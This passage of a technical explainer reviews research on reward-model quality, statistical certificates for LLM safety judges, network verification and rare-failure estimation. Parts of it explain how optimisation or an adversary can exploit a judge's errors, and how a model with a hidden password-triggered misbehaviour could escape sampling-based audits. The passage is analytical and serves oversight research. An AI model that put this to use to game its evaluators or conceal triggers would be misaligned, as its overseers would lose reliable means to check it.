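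These weights can become enormous. If the new policy makes every token 1 per cent more likely, a pair of 1,000-token responses gets a weight of 1.01²⁰⁰⁰, or about 440 million. The paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, so it would be too large to be useful here. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened the weights in their language-model experiments, mainly by raising them to the power 0.001. This turns 440 million into 1.02, so very little of the theoretical correction remains.

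The method nevertheless raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter policy's summaries against the reference summaries to 73.6 per cent, from 62.9 per cent with standard PPO, as judged by a gold reward model. But the method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the initial one. In a separate comparison with one run per method, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent, about two-thirds of the gain from the full method, which reached 71.7 per cent.

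The researchers directly measured the loss of accuracy only in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions. In that problem, the reward model quickly became less accurate on the current policy's actions, and the true reward rose and then fell. The language-model results are consistent with such a loss, but in those experiments the researchers measured only the quality of the final policies.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach poorly

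A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it orders responses, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the differences between their scores. If the model scores a good response 0.501 and a bad one 0.500, it ranks them correctly, but the difference is too small to change the policy much.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a theorem about reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

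(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the reward variance is 1,000 times smaller, the lower limit on training time is 10 times higher. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly during training. A second theorem shows that for any initial policy, training is arbitrarily slow with some perfectly accurate reward model, but fast with another that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly. The inaccurate model works because it gives one very good response a much higher score than all the others.

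Most of a reward model's range may separate gibberish from fluent text, leaving little difference between the scores of the fluent responses that the policy writes. Multiplying every score by a constant therefore does not always help.

In the main experiment, ArmoRM served as the true reward. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from the policy and from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. They then put all the scores on a common scale. The table shows the two extremes of the mixture, the compressed version and the true reward:

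| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward was perfectly accurate, but training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the learned models worked better than the true reward itself. Across the six reward models, the improvement after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. It correlated most strongly, at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy. Six models are a small sample, and one of them was built to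 be accurate but uninformative, which helps to explain the negative correlation.

High variance mainly speeds up training. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall. High variance also doesn't help without some accuracy. In another experiment, training on the public reward model with the highest variance raised that model's scores the most but not the true reward. For best-of-N, which uses only the ranking, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

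Variance also depends on the policy. In tests with several language models, the best reward model for one was not always the best for another, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every developer.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

A follow-up by some of the same researchers asks which individual errors matter. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simple policy in which training pushes each response up or down by

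probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score)

Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1 per cent, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10 per cent, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.82. The initial push toward the mediocre response is its probability times the gap between its reward and the average, or 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.162, which is about 89 times the push toward the best response. The policy soon produces the mediocre response almost every time, so the average rises to nearly 0.8 and there is little left to push the policy further. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay in reaching the best response can be arbitrarily long if that response is rare enough at the start.

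A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre response at −1 would prevent the delay, so this error helps. Some moderate errors are harmful for the same reason. If a bad but common response gets a mediocre score, the policy can get stuck on it even though the best response still scores higher.

A response wrongly scored below the policy's average generally gains no probability, so the error does little harm unless the response is actually among the best. An error in the score of a very unlikely response also has little effect, but the guarantee of this weakens quickly with training. For a reward error of 1 and features of length 1, limiting the change in the policy's behaviour to 1 per cent requires the response's initial probability to be below about 10⁻⁶ for one unit of training time and 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for two. The guarantee also applies to gradual training from a fixed start. A deliberate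 search for high scores, like the one that beat KataGo, can find errors that ordinary training would hardly ever encounter.

The theory also applies to rewards for partly correct answers. In the experiments, a model was trained to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier for the initial policy, giving half a point for each could teach the model only the easier one, while rewarding only full success could teach it both. In other cases, partial credit worked better.

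Shang and colleagues used the analysis to improve the usual accuracy measure. Their version does not count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. The new measure usually predicted how much the policy improved better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. To find out which reward model works best for a particular policy, a developer still has to train with several of them and compare the results, which requires a trusted measure of quality.

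## Certificates computed from labelled samples

An audit counts an evaluator's errors on cases that someone has labelled. A certificate uses that count to calculate an upper bound on the error rate across all cases from the same source, with a stated chance that the bound is wrong. Most of this work concerns judges that give yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether a chatbot's answer is safe, because their errors are easy to define and count. The bound applies to the average error, not the worst-case error, and is calculated as if the labels were correct.

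### A fixed judge and fresh labels

Suppose people label n new cases after a judge is finished, and the cases are drawn independently from the same distribution as those it will face. If the judge's true error rate is u, it gets all n right with probability (1 − u)ⁿ. When it makes no errors, the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate is the value of u that makes this probability 5 per cent. This is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. A judge that makes no errors in 792 cases is therefore certified, at 95 per cent confidence, to have an error rate of at most about 0.38 per cent.

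The rule does not depend on the number of weights in the judge or the number of possible inputs, so a few hundred labels can certify a judge with billions of weights. Lower error rates require larger samples. Certifying an error rate of one in a million requires about 3 million cases without an error, which would take 50,000 hours to label at one per minute. A single error raises the requirement to about 4.7 million cases.

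For a judge that makes some errors, the exact upper bound on the error rate comes from a 1934 paper by Clopper and Pearson. It is the error rate at which the chance of seeing this many errors or fewer is 5 per cent. With 8 errors in 792 cases, the observed rate is 1 per cent and the bound is 1.8 per cent.

A good judge can still fail to get a certificate if the sample is too small. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate how many labels give an 80 per cent chance of certifying an error rate below 10 per cent:

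| Groups certified together | True error rate | Labels needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

A developer might want separate certificates for 50 tools or 50 kinds of harmful content. The 5 per cent chance of a false certificate must then cover all 50 groups together, so each group must pass a stricter test. The margin between the true rate and the target matters much more than this stricter test. In the last row, the 50 groups need about 670,000 labels in total.

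Choosing among several judges requires the same correction. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) study language models that block attacks according to instructions in a system prompt. Their simpler method generates N prompts from training data and tests each on labelled attacks held out from training, allowing a failure probability of 0.05/N per prompt. From the prompts that pass, it picks the one that blocks the fewest harmless requests. For a prompt that misses none of the n test attacks, testing 20 prompts instead of one raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 3/n to about 6/n.

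This correction is not enough if the developer rewrites prompts after seeing their test results, because each new prompt then depends on the labels. For this case, Jawad and colleagues limit how much information the search gets from the certification set. Their method computes a bound from the training data, then checks whether the certification set supports it. A successful check reveals only that it succeeded, while a failed one releases a rounded estimate and uses up part of a fixed budget. The search stops when the budget runs out. In tests on four datasets of attacks, the selected prompts consistently kept the missed-attack rate within the target.

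### Reusing the training data

The 3/n rule fails for a judge tested on its own training data, because the judge could have memorised the answers. Holding back labels for the test solves this but leaves fewer for training. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") allow the same labels to be used for training and testing, but the bounds are looser the more the judge could have memorised.

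One version measures this by the length of the judge's description in bits:

1. Before seeing the data, fix a binary code for every possible judge, so that no code is the beginning of another.
2. Give a judge with a code of b bits a failure probability of 0.05 × 2⁻ᵇ. By a result called Kraft's inequality, these probabilities add up to at most 0.05.
3. All the bounds then hold together with 95 per cent probability, so the bound for the trained judge holds however training selected it.

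For a judge with no training errors, the bound is now about (3 + 0.69b)/n. Each bit of description adds 0.69/n, because it doubles the number of judges that training could have selected.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, apply this idea to safety judges. Their theorem is equivalent to the following statement, which holds with 95 per cent probability for all judges at once:

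kl(training error, true error) ≤ [B × ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2n))/0.05)] / n

Here, kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no events with probabilities q and p. B is the length of the judge's code, including a prefix that gives the code's length. The certified error is the largest true error that satisfies the inequality. It rises with both the training error and B.

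### An 80-bit update

If a developer makes the judge by fine-tuning an existing model, the original weights can form part of the decoder, provided that they were fixed before anyone drew the certification sample. The code then has to describe only the change made by fine-tuning.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard way to fine-tune large models efficiently, adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. Even this smaller update takes far too many bits to encode for the bound to be useful. Lamb and colleagues instead build on TinyLoRA, which combines fixed parts of the original weights with fixed random matrices and learns only how strongly to apply them.

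The most compact version learns one number per layer. Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety judge with 8 billion weights, has 32 layers. The researchers round each number to −1, 0 or 1 times a scale, which takes 2 bits per layer. A separate 16-bit scale for each layer would bring the total to 576 bits, but sharing one scale across all layers reduces it to 64 + 16 = 80 bits. A complete description needs a few more bits for the random seed and the choice of settings.

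For an illustration with 80 bits, 792 cases and no training errors, the calculation goes as follows:

- The length prefix adds 11 bits, so B = 91 and B × ln 2 = 63.1.
- The other term in the numerator is 6.7, so the right-hand side is 69.8/792 = 0.088.
- With no training errors, kl(0, p) = −ln(1 − p), so the certified error is 1 − e^(−0.088), or 8.4 per cent.

With 576 bits, it would be 41 per cent.

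The held-out bound for the same number of clean cases is 0.38 per cent, about 22 times lower, but it requires 792 labels not used in training. A fairer comparison is the number of cases a developer would have to hold back to match the compression bound of 8.4 per cent, which is only 34 if the judge gets them all right. The compression bound is therefore useful mainly when labels are so scarce that holding back even a small test set would noticeably harm training.

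### Five judges and four datasets

Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned five judges with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, from the Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard families, on four public datasets. The table gives the range over the five judges. "Compact" refers to the version with a single shared scale and up to four learned numbers per layer:

| Dataset | Training cases | Certified error, compact | Test error, compact | Test error, LoRA |
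|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

The certified error for ordinary LoRA was 100 per cent in every case, which is vacuous. On BeaverTails, LoRA descriptions took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. Even the shortest would give an error bound of about 84 per cent for a judge with no training errors.

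Yet the LoRA judges made fewer errors on the test data in every row. A vacuous certificate therefore means only that this method cannot rule out a bad judge. On BeaverTails, the compact judges had useful bounds but were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points less accurate than the LoRA judges, and on Aegis one of them made more than twice as many errors as its LoRA counterpart.

The judge with the best certificate can also have a higher test error than another candidate. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard on Egida, selecting by certificate gave a bound of 39.4 per cent and a test error of 20.4 per cent. Selecting by error on a small validation set gave a looser bound of 56.8 per cent but a lower test error of 16.8 per cent.

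The bounds on BeaverTails are within about 2 percentage points of the test errors, so better theory could lower them only slightly. They are high because the judges are wrong on about one case in six. On Egida, much of the bound comes from the number of bits needed to describe the update. With a training error of 17 per cent, the 80-bit example above would have a certified error of about 36 per cent, close to the values in the table.

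Lamb and colleagues also compared their compression bounds with held-out bounds. The held-out bounds became tighter than the compression bounds once the researchers reserved about 10 per cent of the training data on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and 1 per cent on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two stayed within 3 percentage points of each other. Held-out bounds are therefore often the better choice for a developer who only wants a bound on the error. The compression bounds also help to explain why training generalises, since their tightness depended more on the length of the update than on the size of the judge.

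The certificates assume that the original models' weights contain no information about the certification sample. If a judge had already been trained on a public benchmark used for certification, the bound would no longer hold. Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware of any such overlap.

The same accounting applies to prompts. A prompt adds bits only if it was chosen using the data. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 100-token prompt takes about 1,700 bits if every token is equally likely. Even with no errors on 792 cases, the bound on the error rate would be 78 per cent. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) therefore uses more informative priors, which amount to shorter codes for more plausible prompts.

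### Certifying the policy instead of the checker

Compression bounds can also apply to a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) study policies trained on scores from a fixed program, such as a set of unit tests for code. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the average score the program will give the policy on new problems.

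A policy's response to a prompt is random, unlike the verdict of a fixed judge. The proof therefore treats the random numbers that select each token as part of the input. Once these numbers are fixed, the response depends only on the prompt and the policy, so the compression argument applies as before.

To get a short description, the researchers first train a large update by reinforcement learning and then train a TinyLoRA update to imitate the result. Only the second update's description length counts in the bound, because the bound holds however training found that update. The compact policies kept 84 to 97 per cent of the performance of standard LoRA. The certified accuracy was within 6 to 11 per cent of the measured accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

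These certificates guarantee the policy's score, not the checker's accuracy. If weak unit tests accept a wrong program, it still counts as a success. If a policy has a certified score of 70 per cent and up to 5 per cent of its responses are wrong but pass the tests, the certificate guarantees only that at least 65 per cent are correct. The 5 per cent bound has to come from a separate audit of the tests. If a learned reward model replaced the unit tests, that audit would be the hard part.

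### Testing a model with an imperfect judge

A judge that is often wrong can still support a valid test of another model if its error rates are known. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who wants to show that a model fails on less than a fraction α of prompts. People label a small sample of responses, and the judge labels both this sample and a much larger one.

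Let T be the share of failures that the judge flags and F the share of good responses that it flags. A model that fails at rate R has a flag rate of F + (T − F)R. Testing whether R is below α is therefore the same as testing whether the flag rate is below F + (T − F)α. With T = 90 per cent, F = 10 per cent and α = 10 per cent, the flag-rate threshold is 18 per cent.

The developer knows T and F only from the human labels, so the test has to allow for errors in both. Feng and colleagues lower the threshold by 1.64 standard errors for a 5 per cent risk of certifying a bad model. The squared standard error is

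(flag threshold's own variance)/n_J + α² × T(1 − T)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × F(1 − F)/n₀

where n_J is the number of responses in the large sample, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and good responses in the human-labelled sample. The variance of a share x is x(1 − x).

The following table uses α = 10 per cent, 10,000 responses labelled by the judge, and 500 labelled by people, 50 of them failures. It shows the highest estimated failure rate at which the model would pass:

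| Evidence | T and F estimated | T and F known exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 7.8% | – |
| Judge with T = 90%, F = 10% | 7.1% | 9.2% |
| Judge with T = 95%, F = 2% | 8.7% | 9.4% |

A higher limit makes it easier for a good model to pass. The better judge improves on the human labels alone, but using the weaker one is worse than using no judge, even though it labelled 20 times as many responses. Most of the uncertainty with the weaker judge comes from estimating F on 450 good responses, so more verdicts from it would hardly help. Feng and colleagues derive the general condition under which a judge is worth using, and show that all the practical methods they tested fall well short of a test with known error rates.

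The method assumes that T and F are the same in both samples. This assumption can easily fail when a developer measures them on one model and uses them for another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows this for AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks. It cites an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84 to 88 per cent of successes among the shortest attempts but only 18 to 48 per cent among the longest.

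Suppose a judge correctly labels 85 per cent of successes and 90 per cent of failures in the calibration data. A new agent succeeds half the time, but its attempts are longer, and the judge correctly labels only 45 per cent of its successes. The judge therefore labels 27.5 per cent of all attempts as successes. Correcting this figure with the old error rates gives an estimate of 23 per cent, which is even further from the true 50 per cent.

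In simulations with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that nominal 95 per cent intervals based on this correction contained the true success rate 1.6 per cent of the time. The correction did not rank all four agents correctly in any of 250 runs.

Random human audits solved the problem. A statistical model predicts the outcome of every attempt, using the judge's verdict, and these predictions are added up. Each attempt also has a known chance, say 10 per cent, of being labelled by a person. For every labelled attempt, the prediction is subtracted from the label, and ten times the difference is added to the total. On average, these corrections cancel the errors in the predictions, however bad the judge is. The resulting intervals contained the true rate about 94 to 95 per cent of the time.

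Developers must also decide in advance when to stop an audit, or use a method that allows repeated checks. Ameur and colleagues simulated audits of up to 3,000 attempts and recomputed the intervals after every attempt. Ordinary 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate after every attempt in only 53.5 per cent of the audits. Wider intervals designed for continuous monitoring did so in 99.5 per cent.

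### Letting the judge abstain

Another way to get a lower certified error is to let the judge decline difficult cases and pass them to people. This requires a confidence score for each verdict and a threshold below which the judge abstains. Conformal risk control and related methods choose the threshold from labelled data. A common procedure has three steps:

1. List possible thresholds from strict to lenient before seeing the certification labels.
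2. For each threshold in turn, compute an upper bound on the error rate among the verdicts it accepts.
3. Stop at the first bound above the target, and use the last threshold that passed.

This order avoids dividing the failure probability among the thresholds. The procedure can issue a false certificate only if it passes the first threshold that is truly too lenient, which happens with probability at most 5 per cent.

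*SCOPE* (2026) applies risk control to judges that compare two responses, to limit the error rate among the comparisons they accept. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) combines several judges for the same purpose. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) also lets a judge look up evidence before abstaining. An error in these papers often means a disagreement with human raters, so *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) warns against treating such guarantees as certificates of absolute correctness.

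There is a minimum share of cases on which any such system must abstain. If its error rate on all cases is μ and the target is α, abstaining on a share a removes errors from at most a share a of the cases. The accepted cases contribute errors of at most α(1 − a), so μ ≤ a + α(1 − a), which gives

a ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

A judge that is wrong 20 per cent of the time must abstain on at least 15.8 per cent of cases to reach a 5 per cent error rate on the rest. It reaches this minimum only if it would have got nearly all of the abstained cases wrong.

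Real confidence scores are much less precise. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested six language models on extraction, question answering and classification. Their average confidence was between 74 and 97 per cent, while their error rates ranged from 3 to 80 per cent depending on the dataset. For target error rates below 20 per cent, the best of three methods found a certified threshold in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target.

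### When the cases change

All these guarantees assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. For a judge of chatbot answers, that distribution depends on the users' prompts and the chatbot's weights, system prompt and sampling settings. Lamb and colleagues note that changing any of these requires a new certificate.

The guarantee may not hold even when the judge is used on only part of the original distribution. The responses in Egida come from ten language models. If each produced a tenth of them, a certified error of 8.4 per cent would allow an error rate of up to 84 per cent on any one model's responses.

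Such failures are common in experiments. When Kotte chose thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested models that choose from a list of options under ten kinds of change, such as new topics, reordered options or a missing correct answer. The error rate exceeded a target of 10 per cent in 3 to 5 of 27 tests with a certified threshold based on several measures of uncertainty, and in 9 to 14 with standard conformal prediction sets. Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for changes that the calibration data do not represent.

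A guarantee can still hold after the data change, if the form of the change is known. If a judge has a certified error of 2 per cent on mathematics questions and 10 per cent on medical ones, its error on any mixture of the two is at most 10 per cent, as long as the distribution of questions within each subject stays the same. *CS-WCP* (2026) develops this idea for prediction sets, which contain every verdict the judge cannot rule out. It combines the sets for all plausible proportions of the groups.

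Developers usually have plenty of new cases without labels. These can reveal that the prompts or scores have changed, but not whether the relation between a score and the truth has changed, so they cannot confirm that a certificate still holds. For example, an answer that names the current holder of an office can become wrong after an election, even though its text and the judge's score stay the same.

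Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that no method can repair a judge's probabilities from unlabelled data alone without further assumptions. If the judge gives every answer the same score, the unlabelled data look the same whether half or all of the answers are correct. Any method therefore reports the same probability in both cases, and it must be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

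A few labels from a new task can be more useful than a sophisticated test. Afrin and Shihab developed a certificate that uses differences in average accuracy and average score to prove that a judge's probabilities have become unreliable. Even with 1,024 labels, it detected only 13 per cent of failures. Rescaling the judge's scores with 16 labels from the new task caused harm in 9 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for a correction fitted on the old task.

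### Selection against the judge

Optimisation changes the distribution of responses even if the prompts and the original chatbot stay the same. Suppose a judge has a certified error of 1 per cent on a chatbot's responses, and the developer then uses the judge's scores for best-of-N sampling. This method returns any response at most N times as often as the chatbot does, so the certified error on the selected responses is N per cent. At N = 100 it reaches 100 per cent, and the certificate is vacuous.

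The actual error can come close to this limit. If the 1 per cent consists of bad responses that the judge scores above all others, best-of-100 returns one of them whenever the draws include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

A certificate can allow for best-of-N selection in advance if N is small. To guarantee an error of at most 5 per cent at N = 100, the judge's certified error on ordinary responses must be at most 0.05 per cent. Certifying this takes about 6,000 labelled cases without a mistake. At N = 10,000, it takes about 600,000. Reinforcement learning has no built-in limit like N, because a policy can learn to produce almost nothing but responses that were extremely rare before training.

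A yes-or-no filter has a similar problem. If a judge approves 2 per cent of responses and is wrong on 1 per cent of all responses, up to half of those it approves may be bad, even though the certificate of 1 per cent is correct.

Labelling the selected responses avoids this loss. If people check n responses that best-of-100 has returned and find no errors, the 3/n rule applies directly to the combined system of chatbot and judge. In training, however, each update to the policy can change the distribution of responses, and labels from an earlier version then no longer certify the current one. An attacker who searches for the judge's mistakes after certification, as the adversary did with KataGo, can also choose cases that an earlier random sample was unlikely to include.

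## Bounds that do not rest on sampling, and the missing ground truth

The 3/n rule requires about 3 billion labelled cases without a mistake to certify an error rate of one in a billion. Two lines of research use the network's weights instead of labelled cases, and others try to reduce how much people have to check.

### Propagating intervals through a network

Verification tools compute limits on a network's output for every input in a region at once. Consider a network that turns a single number x into a score using two neurons:

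h₁ = max(0, x + 1)

h₂ = max(0, x)

score = h₁ − h₂

Suppose x can be anything from −2 to 2. Then h₁ lies between 0 and 3, and h₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ − h₂ is at least 0 − 2 = −2 and at most 3 − 0 = 3. This calculation, called interval bound propagation, proves both bounds for every x in the range without testing any of them.

The true range is only 0 to 1. The intervals are too wide because they combine values that cannot occur together. h₁ reaches 3 only at x = 2, where h₂ is 2, not 0. In a deeper network, each layer starts from the previous layer's overly wide ranges. If every layer made the range five times too wide, as happens here, ten layers would make it about 10 million times too wide.

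Tighter methods preserve each neuron's dependence on x by bounding the neuron between two straight lines. Over this region, h₁ is at most 0.75(x + 2) and h₂ is at least 0.75x. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels x, so h₁ − h₂ is at most 1.5. A similar pair of lines gives a lower limit of −0.5.

Branching on the sign of x closes the remaining gap. If x is at most 0, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is between 0 and 1. If x is at least 0, the score is (x + 1) − x = 1.

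| Method | Proven range of the score |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −2 to 3 |
| Straight lines | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| Straight lines with one split | 0 to 1 |

The number of cases can double with every neuron that could be either on or off, so tools split only where the bounds are too loose to settle the question. No method is likely to be fast on every network. One set of test problems encodes the logic problem 3-SAT in networks with a single hidden layer, so a verifier that was fast on all of them would mean that P = NP.

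### What current verifiers can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools performed on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branching. It settled 3,164 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks varied widely in size:

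| Test set | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | Safety conditions hold in every state, with 2 to 6 variables |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | The class stays the same throughout a region of 30 inputs |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice meets set conditions over ranges of 5 inputs |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel value |
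| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them |

Verification is easier for small regions and for networks trained with certain methods, so difficulty does not depend on size alone. Even on networks trained this way, α,β-CROWN exceeded the limit of 1,000 seconds per problem on 5 per cent of 60,000 image problems. One of these networks classified 57 per cent of ordinary images correctly, but the tool could certify correct and stable answers for only 35 per cent. A judge with 8 billion weights is about 100,000 times larger than the vision transformers in the table.

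### A limit on change, not on error

The sentence classifiers come closest to a learned evaluator. One of them detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A separate language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The researchers generate rewordings of a sentence and draw the smallest box that contains all their points, and the verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same class. The proof covers only the small classifier, not the language model. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and the box may contain sentences with a different meaning.

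Even for a complete evaluator, a proof of this kind would bound only how much the score changes. A reward model that scores every response 7 would pass every such test. Proving that the scores are right would require a formula for the right score, and developers train reward models because they don't have one.

Value functions are easier to specify, because the Bellman equation defines the correct values. If the rewards and transitions are known and simple enough, a verifier could bound the largest Bellman residual, which would also bound the error, as Guestrin and colleagues did for factored problems. The control certificates in the competition involve a similar check across a whole state space. Small critics for physical systems are the best case for verification and could have guarantees of accuracy. For a chatbot's critic, the equation would include both the policy and the reward model,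 each with billions of weights. Even then, a proof would establish only that the critic predicts the reward model's scores correctly.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

When proof is infeasible, an estimate may still be possible. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied small transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of, for example, hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, and the rare event was the model predicting a particular next token. They measured the probabilities of these events by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, and chose events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

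**Importance sampling** draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change. If the new distribution makes the relevant inputs a million times as likely, each occurrence counts as one millionth of an occurrence. Wu and Hilton tested two versions. One uses gradients to adjust each token position separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter together.

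**Activation extrapolation** estimates an event's probability from the model's internal activations instead of searching for inputs that cause the event. The main version splits the final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are independent. It can then combine every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 samples into about 4 billion artificial ones. Suppose the event requires both parts to be extreme, and each is extreme once in 10,000 runs. The method would estimate a probability of one in 100 million, even if both parts were never extreme in the same sampled run.

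The table shows the average loss over eight kinds of input. An exact estimate has a loss of 0, one that is ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Activation extrapolation | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
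| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

All three methods beat guessing, but none was precise. The losses also include a correction fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens, and an auditor might not have those probabilities. More samples improved activation extrapolation only up to a point, and Wu and Hilton attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption.

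They remain interested in it because importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the event. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces one particular code is computationally infeasible, but treating the output as random gives an estimated probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains a secret password could pose the same problem for a search.

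*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into less rare stages. If each of nine successive score levels has a one-in-ten chance of leading to the next, the rare event's probability is the product of those chances, one in a billion.

These experiments concern single tokens and simple input distributions. Estimating how often a judge approves bad answers would also require a formal definition of a bad answer. Wu and Hilton suggest using another model's verdict as the definition, but that model's errors would then affect the estimate.

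### Heuristic explanations

Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose wider programme tries to explain a network's behaviour well enough to estimate it without relying on sampled outputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of ARC's researchers, gives the central rule, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

Suppose we want to estimate the share of numbers up to 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. We check 1,000 of them and find that 520 do. If we treated these as a sample, we would estimate the share at 52 per cent. In ARC's kind of estimate, we start by presuming that the share is half and that different numbers are unrelated, so the 1,000 checks raise the expected count by only 20 out of about a billion numbers.

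ARC conjectures that for any network architecture, such an estimator can do at least as well as sampling, on average over random weights. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, calls this the matching sampling principle. ARC now has an algorithm that beats sampling at estimating the average output of simple layered networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The algorithm passes means, variances and higher statistics from layer to layer, much as a verifier passes intervals.

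The two-neuron network shows why an estimate is not a bound. If x is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the score has a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.40. Treating the score as normal too gives a 21 per cent chance that it is above 1, and the same chance that it is at least 1. The true chances are zero and 50 per cent, because the score never exceeds 1 and is exactly 1 whenever x is positive. Unlike a bound, which may be loose but is correct if its assumptions hold, a heuristic estimate can be too high or too low, and the calculation does not show by how much.

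Training also creates structure that random networks lack. ARC hopes to detect this structure as it forms and use it to correct the estimates, but says in the same overview that it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. ARC argues for watching training, and not just inspecting the result, because cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its behaviour. A related project, which would detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, is mostly on hold because nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture. ARC also still needs a mathematical definition of good behaviour.

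Critics doubt that explanations will cover the failures that matter most. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that an explanation of limited size would have to include a model's hidden plan to misbehave while leaving out countless other details that, like the plan, do not affect training performance. In a later reply, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that the answers to most such questions were much clearer in 2026 than in 2025. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director calls the programme an ambitious bet. The best argument for it is that sampling and search can both miss a well-hidden trigger, and proofs do not scale to large models.

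### How many labels a judge can save

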